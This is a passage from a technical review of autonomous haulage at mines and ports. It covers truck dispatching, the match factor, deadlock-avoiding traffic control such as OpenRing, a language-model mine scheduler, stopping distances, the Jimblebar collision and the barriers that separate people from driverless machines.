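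The dispatcher then picks the truck whose assignment would lose the fewest tonnes of production. Each truck on the south route carries about 500 tonnes an hour, so one that has to drive three minutes out of its way loses 25 tonnes. A closer truck that is still tipping would leave the shovel idle for two minutes and lose 40 tonnes, so the dispatcher sends the more distant one. The dispatcher then moves the south route to the bottom of the list and turns to the next route.

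This procedure is fast, but Moradi Afrapoli and colleagues find several weaknesses in it. It accounts for trucks already on their way but not for how the present choice will affect later ones, much like a port dispatcher that takes jobs one at a time. The first stage also allows a shovel's flow to fall to zero, so a shovel that digs only waste may get no trucks. The crusher would still meet its target that day, but the waste would continue to cover ore that the mine needs later.

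Other dispatchers look further ahead. At the Mount Wright iron mine in Quebec, the system described in *Evaluation Of The New Truck Dispatching In The Mount Wright Mine* (Soumis, 1989) solved an assignment problem for the next 10 to 15 trucks each time one needed a job. This took half a second on a PDP-11, a 1970s minicomputer. The method in *Optimization-Based Dispatching Policies for Open-Pit Mining* (2020) divides the coming period into short steps and plans the trucks' movements across all of them, using a heuristic for live dispatching. In a wide range of simulated mines, this approach consistently outperformed dispatching by target flows.

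Moradi Afrapoli and colleagues also tested their own dispatching rule, which balances a shovel's need against its distance, on a simulation of the Gol-E-Gohar iron ore mine in Iran. They compared it with a version of Dispatch rebuilt from the published papers. That version sent 20 to 35 per cent more ore to the closer of two plants, while their rule fed both almost equally. They claim a 10 per cent improvement in ore production, but total material moved, including waste, rose by about 3.4 per cent over the 12 weeks they report. The result is weak evidence about the Dispatch that mines buy today, which may have changed a good deal since 1993.

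### The match factor, and what rain does to it

All of these methods depend on having a suitable number of trucks. The mining industry checks this with the match factor, which compares how fast trucks arrive with how fast the loaders can fill them. Burt and Caccetta (2018), in *Match factor extensions*, explain that mines use it both to choose the size of a fleet and to judge how efficiently the fleet works. For one type of truck and one type of loader:

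match factor = (number of trucks × loading time) / (number of loaders × truck cycle time)

The cycle time is a full round trip without queuing. With eight trucks, one shovel, a loading time of 3 minutes and a cycle time of 24 minutes, the ratio is (8 × 3) / (1 × 24) = 1.0. A truck arrives every 3 minutes, just as the shovel finishes loading the previous one. Trucks queue if the ratio is above 1.0, and the shovel waits if it is below.

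When it rains, the mine lowers the speed limit. If 18 of the 24 minutes are driving time and the trucks now travel a quarter slower, driving takes 24 minutes and the full cycle takes 30. The match factor falls to (8 × 3) / (1 × 30) = 0.8. A truck arrives every 3.75 minutes, so the shovel is idle about a fifth of the time and fills 16 trucks an hour instead of 20.

With 200-tonne trucks, that is a loss of 800 tonnes an hour from one shovel. The driverless zone at Chile's Escondida copper mine, with 33 autonomous trucks, moves over 350,000 tonnes a day, according to Hindustan Times' *Mining gets smarter*. Losing a fifth of that would mean 70,000 tonnes a day. A shift supervisor who sees the road drying therefore has a reason to restore the normal limit early.

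The published flow model does not account for the risk of skidding, so a higher speed limit can only improve its plan. The collision on a wet road at the Jimblebar mine in Western Australia shows why someone has to set the limit outside the model, preferably someone who is not responsible for the shift's tonnage.

Spare trucks reduce the conflict between output and caution. Two more trucks would bring the match factor in the rain back to 1.0. In dry weather, the same ten trucks would have a match factor of 1.25 and spend part of the shift queuing. In the rain, they would use that time to drive more slowly. The conflict is worst at a mine that has cut its fleet to a dry-weather match factor of exactly 1.0.

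Even a match factor of 1.0 does not keep every machine busy, because trucks arrive at uneven intervals. Sometimes several queue at the shovel, and at other times the shovel has no truck to load. The times trucks take to position themselves also vary widely. At Gol-E-Gohar, the larger trucks took an average of 79 seconds at the larger shovels, with a standard deviation of 114 seconds. The simple formula also fails for fleets with mixed truck sizes, which are common. Burt and Caccetta extended it to such fleets.

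### Planning every movement together

Two-stage dispatching leaves the trucks' exact movements to the traffic controller. *Eventually Optimal and Scalable Multi-Agent Planning for Block Cave Mining* (Leet, Forte and colleagues, 2026) presents SAMM, a planner that instead chooses destinations, timing and paths in one model. SAMM is for block cave mines, a type of underground mine where narrow tunnels make it hard to plan the three separately.

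In block caving, miners blast the base of an ore body, and the rest gradually collapses under its own weight into funnels called drawbells. Driverless vehicles collect the ore from the drawbells and take it to crushers. Each drawbell has to supply a set share of the ore, perhaps 7 per cent from one and 1 per cent from another, partly to limit stress in the rock. The vehicles are only slightly narrower than the tunnels. They can turn round only at junctions, and a vehicle blocks the tunnel for the others while it loads.

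SAMM divides time into equal steps and finds a plan that the vehicles can repeat indefinitely, because it ends with the fleet in the same arrangement as it began. The plan should deliver as many loads per step as possible, while keeping fixed proportions of loads from each drawbell and preventing two vehicles from occupying conflicting positions. SAMM searches for the best six-step plan, then the best seven-step plan, and so on, keeping the best one so far. Given unlimited time, it would eventually find the best possible plan, but the computing time grows exponentially with the length of the plan.

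The faster version, SAMMS, divides the drawbells into groups and makes a short plan for each. Every short plan starts and ends with the vehicles in the same places, so the mine can run the plans in any order. It runs some more often than others to get the right proportions, and the error in the proportions shrinks the longer the mine operates. Unlike the slower version, SAMMS is not guaranteed to eventually find the best plan, because the best plan for the whole mine may not divide into short plans of this kind.

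Leet and colleagues tested SAMM and SAMMS on seven mines with a 60-second time limit. SAMM finished only on the three smallest, which had 8 to 16 drawbells. On those mines, SAMM took 11 to 58 seconds and its plans delivered 0.89 to 1.78 loads per step. SAMMS took under 3 seconds, but its plans delivered only 0.56 to 1.10 loads per step. SAMMS also produced plans for the four larger mines, which had up to 48 drawbells, although on two of them one run in five failed.

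The paper's results do not support its description of SAMMS's throughput as "near-optimal". Where both planners finished, SAMMS achieved 59 to 63 per cent of SAMM's throughput, and on the larger mines there was no result to compare it with. SAMMS may be even further from the optimum, because the tests stopped SAMM after two attempts without improvement, before it could rule out a better, longer plan.

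The test mines were also artificial, generated by a program from statistics on the layout of real mines, and every vehicle took exactly one step to load. At a working mine, a vehicle that takes two steps to load will still be in the tunnel when the next vehicle is due. The plan avoids collisions only if every vehicle keeps to it, so the mine would still need a traffic controller.

### A language model that schedules the digging

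A dispatcher can only send trucks to rock that the mine has decided to dig. *Sim2Schedule* deals with the earlier choice of which blocks of the deposit to dig and process in each period. The aim is to maximize net present value, which is revenue minus costs, with later money counting for less.

At each step, a simulator lists the permitted actions, such as digging block 12 or processing ore from a block that the mine has already dug. It gives the amount available and the immediate effect on the project's value. The language model proposes one action and an amount. The simulator checks the proposal, rejects it if it breaks a rule, and otherwise updates the mine and produces a new list. The rules require that:

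- the mine removes the blocks above before it digs a deeper one, to keep the slope stable;
- digging and processing stay within capacity;
- the blend meets the plant's grade limits;
- the mine digs a whole block before processing any of its ore.

Two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-R1, ran on local computers without special training. On a mine of 27 blocks over ten periods, GPT-OSS achieved 94.5 per cent of the value found by a conventional solver. A greedy rule, which always takes the most profitable action available, achieved nearly as much, at 92.6 per cent. Without information on the current state of the mine, GPT-OSS did no better than the greedy rule.

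In further tests with 18 to 45 blocks, GPT-OSS always came within about 6 per cent of the solver's result, and within 0.25 per cent at 36 blocks. At 45 blocks it took 31 minutes, while the solver took three and a half hours. But in all except the smallest of these tests, the solver stopped at an answer that could have been 5 to 6 per cent below the optimum. GPT-OSS's result at 36 blocks could therefore be as low as about 94 per cent of the optimum. The study leaves larger models of real mines to future work.

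It also does not test what happens when the simulator is wrong. The simulator produces the list of actions and checks the one chosen, so the same error would affect both. For example, block 12 contains 50 tonnes of rock, and the simulator counts 37 tonnes as ore. If the true amount is 30 tonnes, the schedule includes 7 tonnes of ore that do not exist. At the study's prices, which leave $90 a tonne after processing, the mine would receive $630 less than expected.

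An error in the slope rules would be worse. If the simulator used too steep an angle, it would offer blocks before the mine had cleared enough rock above them. The language model could not detect the error, because its only information about the mine comes from the simulator. Planners can read each decision as it appears in a log, which is an advantage over a solver that gives no output until it finishes. But to identify an unsafe step, they would have to compare it with an independent survey of the slope.

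### How wrong inputs spread through a fleet

Dispatchers have the same weakness, and they pass errors on within minutes. Suppose the software assumes that the shovel in the match factor example loads a truck in 3 minutes, but harder rock has raised the actual time to 4. The planning engine still sets a target of 20 loads an hour, although the shovel can now manage only 15. The dispatcher keeps sending trucks to meet the target, so the queue can grow by five trucks in an hour. The cycle is now 25 minutes, so six or seven trucks would be enough to keep the shovel busy. The extra trucks come from other routes, where shovels may stand idle even though their own data are correct.

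Live measurements can correct this kind of error. In a simulation by Moradi Afrapoli and colleagues, the software recalculated the flows every 30 minutes and after any major change. Random variation needs a different remedy, since even a correct average is wrong for most individual trips. According to Moradi Afrapoli and colleagues, SmartMine, a commercial dispatching package, simulates each possible set of assignments 50 times before choosing one. They object that this may be too slow when a truck is waiting for its assignment.

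Wrong ore grades can go unnoticed for longer, because a truck can weigh its load but cannot measure its iron content. In the blending example, suppose the south shovel's ore contains 62.5 per cent iron instead of 63. Even if every truck follows the plan, the blend comes out at 60.7 per cent, below the limit of 61. This small error is enough because the program had used as much of the cheaper ore as the limit allowed. *A nonpreemptive goal programming approach to truck dispatching in open pit mines* (1998) sets the midpoint between the limits as the target instead. The mine would then take 600 tonnes an hour from the north shovel and 1,400 from the south. The same error would leave the blend at 61.15 per cent, which is still acceptable, but the hauls would be longer.

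White and Olson's model also keeps a running average of recent ore, so that later loads can make up for earlier ones. This helps if the average comes from samples taken at the plant. If it comes from the same grades as the plan, and those grades are wrong, the software will calculate that the blend is acceptable even when it isn't.

An error in road status affects many trucks at once, because dispatch sends every truck travelling between the same two points by the same quickest route. If a road has closed and nobody has updated the site map, the trucks all drive to the closure, where the first has to stop and the others queue behind it. If a road has reopened but the map still shows it as closed, the trucks take a detour, and the loss is harder to see. A detour that adds 6 minutes to a 24-minute cycle cuts the match factor to 0.8, as the rain did.

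Human drivers limit the damage from such errors. A driver who finds a ramp slippery slows down and warns the others by radio. Driverless trucks keep to the speed the software has set unless their own sensors detect a problem, so a wrong speed limit applies to the whole fleet until someone corrects it.

### Ore trains

At some mines the ore continues to the port by driverless train. Rio Tinto's AutoHaul railway in Western Australia serves 18 mines over nearly 2,000 kilometres of main line, and staff can manage operations from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away, according to Hindustan Times. The railway connects the mine's plan to the port's. If a train is late, the stockpile beside the loading point may fill up. The crusher then has to slow down or stop, and the dispatcher has to send trucks bound for it elsewhere, even if every truck and shovel is working properly. A train also has fewer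 ways than a truck to recover from a bad plan, because it cannot steer round an obstacle or overtake the train in front.

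## How traffic control prevents collisions and deadlocks

Even when the dispatcher has sent every vehicle to the right place, two of them may reach the same junction at the same moment. The traffic controller decides which goes first. The vehicles can collide if it admits both, but holding vehicles back can also cause a deadlock, in which each waits for another to move and traffic stops.

### Reserving a stretch of road

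Traffic controllers commonly use reservations, which give one vehicle at a time the right to a stretch of road. Bonetti, Proia and colleagues (2025), in *A Traffic Management System for Large and Heterogeneous Vehicles*, describe a detailed version for factories and warehouses where AGVs of different sizes share narrow corridors. Before any vehicle moves, their software compares the vehicles' outlines along every stretch and lists the stretches that conflict. Two lanes can conflict without crossing, because a long vehicle may swing wide in a bend. The controller then repeats five steps:

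1. Request: the vehicle's plan calls for the next stretch of road.
2. Conflict check: the controller compares the list for that stretch with everything other vehicles currently hold.
3. Grant: if nothing conflicts, the controller adds the stretch to the vehicle's reservation. Otherwise the reservation ends where it is, and the vehicle has to stop there.
4. Travel: the vehicle drives along its reserved road and reports its position.
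5. Release: once the vehicle reaches the end of a stretch, the controller frees it for others.

The planner in this system times the routes so that the vehicles miss one another, but reservations are still needed because real vehicles run late. A vehicle may take longer than planned because it starts from a standstill, or it may brake because its laser scanner has picked up a pallet. Two routes that were three seconds apart in the plan may then overlap. With reservations, the late vehicle keeps its stretch of route reserved for longer and the other one waits.

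All this assumes that a vehicle can stop before its reservation runs out.

### How long a reservation has to be

The reserved road ahead of a vehicle must always be longer than its stopping distance:

d = vt + v²/(2g(μ − s))

Here v is the speed in metres per second, t is the response time before the brakes take hold, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The grip μ is the braking force the tyres can exert on the road, as a fraction of the truck's weight. The downhill slope s is also a fraction, so a 10 per cent descent is 0.1. The first term is the distance the truck covers before it starts to brake, and the second is the distance covered while braking.

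With a response time of 1 second, and with 0.5 and 0.2 as assumed values for good and poor grip, the distances are:

| Road | At 40 km/h | At 20 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Level, μ = 0.5 | 24 m | 9 m |
| 10% descent, μ = 0.5 | 27 m | 9 m |
| Level, μ = 0.2 | 43 m | 13 m |
| 10% descent, μ = 0.2 | 74 m | 21 m |

The slope adds little to the stopping distance when grip is good, but on a slippery road it adds 31 metres at 40 km/h. The formula subtracts slope from grip, which leaves 0.4 for braking on the dry descent but only 0.1 on the slippery one. If grip fell to 0.1, the same as the slope, the truck would not stop until the road levelled out.

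A controller that doesn't account for the rain would still allow 27 metres on the descent. A truck that braked at the last permitted moment would pass the end of its reservation at about 35 km/h. The formula also underestimates the stopping distance, because it is based on the brakes using all the available grip. A real reservation needs a further margin for errors in the truck's position.

Longer reservations give the truck more time to receive its next grant. With 100 metres reserved at 40 km/h, a truck on the dry descent can wait between six and seven seconds for the grant before it has to brake. On the slippery descent it can wait just over two seconds, so a slow radio link that nobody notices in dry weather can make trucks brake repeatedly in the rain.

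A vehicle with a long reservation keeps other vehicles off more of the road. When Bonetti and colleagues reserved ten seconds of travel ahead instead of six, throughput fell from 208 to 199 tasks an hour on the smallest of their three layouts, and from 283 to 276 on the middle one. Whenever a vehicle slowed for an unexpected obstacle, the road it had reserved stayed closed to others. On the largest layout, where all the tracks were one-way, the longer reservation made almost no difference to throughput.

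Six seconds would not suit every site. These AGVs travel at no more than 1 metre per second and can stop in little more than a metre. A vehicle moving at 40 km/h travels 67 metres in six seconds, which is enough for every stopping distance in the table except the one for the slippery descent.

### The Jimblebar collision

In March 2019, two driverless trucks collided at BHP's Jimblebar mine in Western Australia when an empty truck suddenly lost traction during a storm and slid into the path of a loaded one. Nobody was hurt. Andrew Chaplyn, director of mine safety at the state's regulator, said the empty truck was travelling at about 14 km/h at impact and the loaded one at about 27 km/h, according to AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident*. ATN's *WA examining autonomous truck collisions* carries the same statement, so the two reports count as one source.

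The traffic controller may have correctly given the two trucks separate stretches of road and still been unable to prevent the crash, because a sliding truck does not stay within its reservation. The empty truck was probably moving faster than 14 km/h when it began to slide. With a grip of 0.2 on level road, the loaded truck would have needed about 22 metres to stop from 27 km/h, so its obstacle-detection system would have had to react at least that far away.

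A lower speed limit could have helped both trucks. BHP confirmed to the regulator it had not applied its speed restriction procedures to the driverless fleet, "due to the sudden nature of the weather event". The mine seems to have had a suitable procedure but not used it in time. On the slippery descent in the table, slowing from 40 to 20 km/h cuts the stopping distance from 74 metres to 21, which is less than a truck needs at full speed on a dry, level road.

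BHP's explanation is also a reason not to rely on staff to impose the limit, because the limit matters most when a storm arrives faster than people can respond. Software could lower it automatically when, for example, wheels slip on several trucks, although the mine would lose some production to false alarms.

The regulator issued an Improvement Notice requiring adequate controls at the site until it had finished its investigation and a review of the mine's safe systems of work. Chaplyn said that operators run such fleets from control rooms on site and in Perth, and that it was critical to verify local conditions.

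### How four vehicles can block one another

A deadlock is a standstill in which each vehicle waits for space that another waiting vehicle holds. The simplest example has four vehicles on the one-way roads around a block, with room for one vehicle on each side:

- A is on segment 1 and needs segment 2.
- B is on segment 2 and needs segment 3.
- C is on segment 3 and needs segment 4.
- D is on segment 4 and needs segment 1.

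Every reservation is valid and nobody is in danger, but none of the four vehicles can move. An ordinary queue clears when fewer vehicles arrive, but this deadlock will not clear unless the routes change, and the dispatcher may keep sending more vehicles into it. Lin, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenRing* that where each segment holds two vehicles, eight in the wrong places can deadlock a block, even if the rest of the site is empty.

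A site can make deadlocks impossible by design (prevention), refuse individual moves that would lead to one (avoidance), or let deadlocks form and then undo them (detection and recovery). *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Müller, 2025) finds that small changes to a logistics system can change which approach works best.

### Prevention

A simple way to prevent deadlock is to make each vehicle reserve its whole route before it sets off. A vehicle that already holds all the road it needs never has to wait for more, so a ring of vehicles waiting for each other cannot form. However, this leaves a lot of road empty. If a route has four segments that take 30 seconds each, the last one is reserved but unused for 90 seconds before the vehicle reaches it.

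A simpler rule for the block above is to admit no more than three vehicles at a time. One segment is then always free, and the vehicle behind it can move up. But the rule also keeps out a fourth vehicle when one of the three is about to leave the block, even though admitting it would not cause a deadlock.

The planning engine can also prevent deadlocks in the schedule itself. *Petri Net Modeling and Deadlock-Free Scheduling of Attachable Heterogeneous AGV Systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes software that does this for a battery factory in China, where large AGVs carry smaller ones between production chambers. The software represents each candidate schedule as a Petri net, a model in which tokens move from state to state as events occur, and uses the net's structure to find circular waits before any vehicle moves. This check does not delay the vehicles, but it assumes that travel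 times are fixed and vehicles never break down, so one late vehicle could create a circular wait that was not in the schedule.

### Avoidance

Under avoidance, the controller grants a request only if some order of moves would still let every vehicle finish its trip. In the example, A, B and C are on segments 1, 2 and 3, and D is waiting outside the block to enter segment 4. If C also needs segment 4, letting D in would leave all four vehicles waiting for each other, so the controller refuses. C moves into segment 4, B and A move up behind it, and D enters later, when there is room. If C is instead about to leave the block, D can enter at once, because B and A can move up after C leaves, which frees segment 1 for D.

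Throughput falls less than with a fixed cap, because a vehicle waits beside empty road only when its move would be dangerous. But Lin and colleagues note that checking for a safe order is NP-hard in general, which means no known method is fast for every large case. The check becomes easy if every segment has room for at least two vehicles, and their system, OpenRing, relies on this.

### OpenRing

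OpenRing handles speed and safety separately. Any planner can propose routes and the order in which vehicles pass each crossing. A small program called the guard checks each move before the vehicle makes it.

The guard prevents rings of full segments in which the first vehicle on each segment is waiting to enter the next. If a move would fill the last place on a segment, the guard checks which segment the first vehicle there is due to enter next. If that segment is also full, it checks the first vehicle there, and so on. If the chain reaches an exit or a segment with room, the move is safe. If the chain leads back to the original segment, the guard blocks the move. Another vehicle already in the chain can then always take the free place, which moves backwards round the ring as each vehicle advances. The guard applies a similar test when the planner proposes changing a vehicle's route.

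A second type of standstill can occur even with free space on every segment. If the plan requires vehicle A to cross before B, and A has stopped, B waits at an open crossing and others queue behind it. In one simulation by Lin and colleagues, an existing method that keeps to the planned order brought all 72 vehicles to a halt in just over four minutes. In OpenRing, the planned order therefore normally lapses after 10 seconds, and whichever vehicle can cross safely may then go.

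Lin and colleagues prove that under these rules no ring of full segments can form, whatever the planner outputs. Once disturbances end, traffic will move again, and if no more vehicles enter, every vehicle will eventually leave. These guarantees hold even if the planner fails completely. In a physics simulation, they switched the planner off 200 seconds into a 600-second run, and the site still handled 29 vehicles a minute, compared with 31 when the planner kept running.

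They also ran three published planners, PBS, PIBT and LaCAM, on eight simulated layouts, including grids, a warehouse and a hall with a roundabout. On their own, the planners deadlocked in 80 of 126 runs (18 of 42 for PBS, 25 for LaCAM and 37 for PIBT). Inside OpenRing, they never deadlocked in 126 runs.

The 80 deadlocks make the planners look weaker than they are, because vehicles had to keep to the planned order even when one was running late. In an idealised model with exact timing, where vehicles could also wait inside a crossing, PIBT and LaCAM had no deadlocks in 132 runs each when they were free to change routes. The traffic was also very heavy. On the grids, OpenRing itself could deliver only about two thirds of the vehicles that arrived. A port or mine that limits the size of its fleet should have fewer deadlocks, with or without a guard.

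Simple rules did badly in this heavy traffic. Serving vehicles in order of arrival led to deadlock in all 36 runs on the two smaller grids. The usual roundabout rule, under which entering vehicles give way to those already on the roundabout, failed in every run in the hall. A vehicle whose exit was full stayed on the roundabout and blocked those behind it.

### What the guarantee costs, and where it applies

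A controller that must cope with any vehicle stopping at any moment cannot admit more vehicles to a segment than can stand there. Lin and colleagues express this as a limit on the flow through each segment:

flow ≤ B / T

B is the number of stationary vehicles that fit on the segment, and T is the shortest time a vehicle can take to drive through it. If two trucks fit and the drive takes 60 seconds, the limit is 120 trucks an hour. That is six times as many as the shovel in the match factor example could load, so the limit would rarely matter on a mine's haul roads. It is more likely to matter on short, busy segments near a quay.

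In the tests, the guarantee caused little loss of throughput. In the idealised model, on routes with several turns, OpenRing delivered 98.9 per cent of arrivals and PIBT 99.8 per cent. With realistic vehicle movements, OpenRing did better than the same type of planner without the guard and the time limit on orders. On the two smaller grids, it handled 49 vehicles a minute and the other planner 46. In the hardest tests, 40 per cent of vehicles stopped in an aisle for 5 to 10 seconds and the controller received its information half a second late. OpenRing then handled 41 vehicles a minute and the other planner 34. The guard refused fewer than 2 per cent of moves.

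The check requires each segment of the layout to be one-way and to hold at least two vehicles, which must leave in the order they entered. A haul road with a lane in each direction qualifies because each lane counts as a one-way segment. The check doesn't cover single lanes that vehicles use in both directions, such as the narrow tunnels of a block cave mine or a ramp that roadworks have reduced to one lane. Yard positions with room for only one vehicle would also need a different check.

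The proof holds for any planner, provided that vehicles keep a safe distance from one another and disturbances stop them only before they pass the stop line at a crossing. It does not cover a truck that breaks down in the middle of a junction or slides into one, as the empty truck at Jimblebar may have done. The guarantee also applies to the traffic as a whole, so an individual vehicle could still wait a very long time.

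All the tests were simulations of warehouse robots less than 1.5 metres long. The guard's logic does not depend on a vehicle's size, but the tests did not cover whether a loaded haul truck can meet the conditions in bad weather.

### Corridors, detection and recovery

Bonetti and colleagues focus mainly on two-way corridors. If two AGVs enter a corridor from opposite ends, neither can pass and one has to reverse. Their planner normally looks 30 seconds ahead, and further if it has time. For a vehicle in a corridor, it always looks ahead to when the vehicle exits, so it can find the conflict before both have entered.

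To test the value of this, they switched it off in a version of the planner that otherwise looked only 30 seconds ahead. On the smallest layout, deadlocks rose from 5 to 17 and throughput fell from 201 to 184 tasks an hour. On the middle one, deadlocks rose from 7 to 26 and throughput fell from 272 to 241 tasks an hour.

Some deadlocks form anyway, often because a vehicle's task changes unexpectedly. The system detects them by building a graph of which vehicle is waiting for which and searching it for loops. It then plans new paths for the vehicles in the loop and any stuck behind them. If there is no detour and no room to reverse, a person has to switch the vehicles to manual mode and move them.

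The throughput cost of this approach depends on how often deadlocks occur, and that rises quickly with the number of vehicles. On the middle layout, over about ten hours:

| AGVs | Tasks per hour | Deadlocks | Share the system resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 178 | 0 | – |
| 8 | 246 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 283 | 4 | 75% |
| 12 | 242 | 13 | 85% |

The site did less work with 12 vehicles than with eight. Spare vehicles, which help a mine keep up production in the rain, can therefore make traffic worse if the roads have no room for them. With the largest fleet, people had to resolve two of the 13 deadlocks because the system could not. Calculating new paths took about three seconds on average, and the vehicles then needed time to drive them. If recovery fails in a port or mine, someone may have to enter the autonomous operating zone.

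Compared with the conventional traffic manager of TecnoFerrari, an Italian supplier of factory vehicles, the system completed about 11 per cent more tasks on the two cramped layouts and 1 per cent more on the large, regular one. The conventional manager reserves road for vehicles in order of arrival and adds hand-written rules for corridors and junctions. The comparison leaves out time vehicles spent in unresolved deadlocks. This favours the conventional manager, which has no automatic recovery, so the practical difference could be larger. However, one of the researchers works for TecnoFerrari, and each result appears to come from a single run of about ten hours, so a difference of one or two deadlocks between methods could easily be due to chance.

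### Learned policies

Reinforcement learning is another way to handle deadlocks. Müller trained policies for mobile robots on seven types of small grid layout, with features such as narrow passages, corridors and warehouse aisles. At each step, a robot could stay where it was or move one square in any of four directions. It earned rewards for reaching its goal and for all the robots being at their goals together, which discouraged it from blocking the others.

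Müller compared two learning algorithms, PPO and IMPALA, with two conventional path-finding methods, MA-A*, which lets each robot plan for itself, and conflict-based search, which plans centrally. Müller also varied how much the robots shared. In the most successful arrangement, the robots trained together but then each acted separately, using its own view of the nearby squares.

The learned policies did better than the conventional methods in complex, congested layouts. In simple or spacious layouts, the conventional methods remained competitive and needed less computing. This fits the results of Bonetti and colleagues, whose more elaborate planner also brought little benefit where the roads were wide and regular.

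The experiments provide little evidence about collisions, because the software blocked any learned move that would have caused one. Each attempt also ended after 100 steps, so robots could fail because they were slow rather than deadlocked.

A learned policy also has no proof that it will avoid deadlocks on a layout it has not seen. A guard such as OpenRing could provide that guarantee. Lin and colleagues state that the guarantee holds for any planner, including a learned one, that proposes routes and crossing orders. Müller's policies choose one step at a time, so a developer would have to adapt them before using OpenRing.

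### Huawei's claim about paths that never cross

In 2022 Huawei claimed that its planning system for 76 driverless vehicles at the port of Tianjin in China ensures that their paths never cross. According to the company's article in Hellenic Shipping News, *Huawei and Tianjin Port jointly built a driverless, zero-carbon “vehicle-cloud synergy”*, this prevents collisions "even if the network is abruptly disconnected".

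The claim probably means that the short paths the vehicles hold at any one moment do not overlap, since Huawei attributes the result to "dynamic short-path planning". These short paths are effectively reservations. The claim cannot refer to complete journeys, because vehicles that travel between many cranes and many yard blocks have to cross each other's routes, and the same text describes an algorithm for managing intersections.

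On that reading the claim is reasonable, but only under several conditions:

- Each path must be longer than the vehicle's stopping distance. A path of 20 metres would be too short at 40 km/h even on a dry, level road.
- The vehicle must stop at the end of its path if no new one arrives.
- The controller must keep the path reserved after it loses contact. If the reservation expires on a timer, another vehicle may drive into the first one.
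- The vehicle must stay on its path, which requires grip, working brakes and an accurate position.
- Everything else on the road must also need the controller's permission to move.

Huawei's text covers only part of this list. It says the planning algorithm keeps each vehicle on its path, describes lane-level positioning, and mentions that ports can set rules for human-driven trucks at intersections. It does not discuss stopping distances or what happens to a path when a vehicle loses contact, and it reports no test with the network disconnected. It therefore supports the idea in principle but is not evidence that the vehicles at Tianjin would stop safely.

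The last condition has since become harder to meet. In March 2026 Huawei (2026) announced a second version of the system for mixed traffic of up to 300 vehicles. Human drivers do not follow paths from the controller, so the system has to use roadside sensors to predict where they are going and replan the driverless vehicles' paths around them. If the network fails, that information stops arriving, but the human drivers can keep driving. A driverless truck then depends on its own sensors to avoid them, even if the controller had carefully separated the planned paths.

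Non-crossing paths do not prevent deadlocks either, because a stopped vehicle still holds the road in front of it. Huawei acknowledges in its announcement that deadlocks are common at intersections. It claims to have resolved them, citing a human intervention rate that has fallen below 0.1 per cent. The 2022 text already gave a remote takeover rate of less than 0.1 per cent. Neither text specifies whether its figure is a share of trips, working time or something else, so the two figures cannot show whether deadlocks have become less common.

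## How people and machines are kept apart

The traffic controller can only hold back vehicles that follow its commands. Surveyors on foot and drivers of road graders don't, so ports and mines use other safeguards to keep people and driverless machines apart. These are fences and gates, permission to enter, closed areas on the site map, position transmitters on driven vehicles and, as the last safeguard, obstacle detection on the driverless machine.

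The NSW Resources Regulator tells mines to plan for contact between machines and pedestrians (authorised or not), people in vehicles, and people on structures such as a conveyor above a stockpile. Mines should assume that a machine could kill anyone it hits. The regulator's fact sheet on collisions, *Principal hazard* (2025), names five critical controls that inspectors will assess: the layout of roads and work areas, the separation of people from machines, proximity detection and collision avoidance, suitable autonomous systems, and isolation of a machine's energy.

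### What each barrier depends on

In its code of practice, the Department of Mines and Petroleum asks mine designers to control the points where people enter and leave the autonomous area, protect and signpost its perimeter, and consider separate roads for light vehicles. A perimeter fence works without anyone's attention, but it doesn't protect the shovel operators, mechanics and road crews who work inside it. Within a pit, the barrier is often a windrow, a ridge of earth that workers have to rebuild whenever the digging moves.

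A gate can also stop a machine when someone enters. PEMA's *Collision Prevention at Ports & Terminals* (2026), a paper by the association of port equipment makers with an insurer and a cargo-handling body, describes such a gate for the lashing platform, a deck on a quay crane where workers fit and remove the pins that lock containers together, away from the traffic below. A fence surrounds the platform, and a curtain of light beams covers the entrance. When a worker walks through the beams, the crane stops raising or lowering its load. It can restart only after the worker has stepped back out and pressed a button outside the danger area. This protects a worker who forgets to warn the crane operator, but whoever presses the button must still check that nobody else is on the platform.

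Entry controls depend on people asking for permission and on someone giving them an up-to-date answer. *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 214*, from the Western Australian safety regulator, WorkSafe WA, describes supervisors who did not follow the entry process, although they presumably knew the rule. During a night shift, they watched an empty haul truck pass through a single-lane controlled area, assumed the way was clear and drove in for a brief inspection. On the ramp out, they collided with a loaded truck travelling at about 20 km/h. WorkSafe WA does not describe the truck as driverless, but people could make the same mistake at a driverless mine.

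The control room can also close a road or work area on the site map, so that the software stops sending driverless machines there. The people inside need no equipment, but the closure protects them only while they are within the area marked on the map. A crew that finishes one pothole and moves 50 metres to the next may be outside it. The closure also doesn't stop vehicles with drivers, who must be told about it some other way.

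A safety bubble is a space around a driven vehicle that the system forbids driverless machines to enter. It moves with the vehicle, which carries a satellite receiver and a radio to report its position. Because the system places the bubble around the last reported position, a report that is one second old leaves the bubble 11 metres behind a vehicle moving at 40 km/h. If the radio network fails, the reports stop. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* notes of one such failure that driven and driverless vehicles may lose contact at the same time.

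This method misses any vehicle without a working transmitter, and it may miss a driver who gets out and walks away. People on foot can wear radio tags, but CyberLogitec, a South Korean supplier of port software, points out that workers forget or lose them and that batteries go flat. CyberLogitec sells a competing method, but its objection would apply to any device that people have to remember to carry.

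Obstacle detection needs no cooperation from the person in the machine's path. The NSW Resources Regulator distinguishes proximity detection, which only gives a warning, from collision avoidance, which automatically puts the machine into a safe state. A driverless machine needs collision avoidance because no one is in the cab to act on a warning.

Every sensor also has gaps. PEMA describes one arrangement for a moving quay crane in which a flat laser scan starts about 1.5 metres above the ground and slopes down to touch it about 15 metres ahead, the crane's maximum braking distance. Five metres ahead, the scan would be about a metre off the ground, so someone who stepped in from the side and bent down there could be underneath it. Lasers that scan in several layers close this gap, radar copes well with dust, rain and fog, and some AI systems can recognise a person when only part of the body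 is visible. None of these helps if it detects the person too late for the machine to stop.

### The water cart and the unmarked loop

WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a collision in which the truck's sensors worked, but too late to prevent it. The collision happened more than a decade ago; the trade publication PACE Today quoted the report when Western Australia launched its 2015 code of practice.

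Driverless trucks were hauling waste rock on a night shift at an open-pit mine. A control-room operator directed one to turn right at an intersection and drive round a loop, which would bring it under the bucket of an excavator on the pit floor. The intersection and loop existed in the control system, but no signs or markings showed them on the ground.

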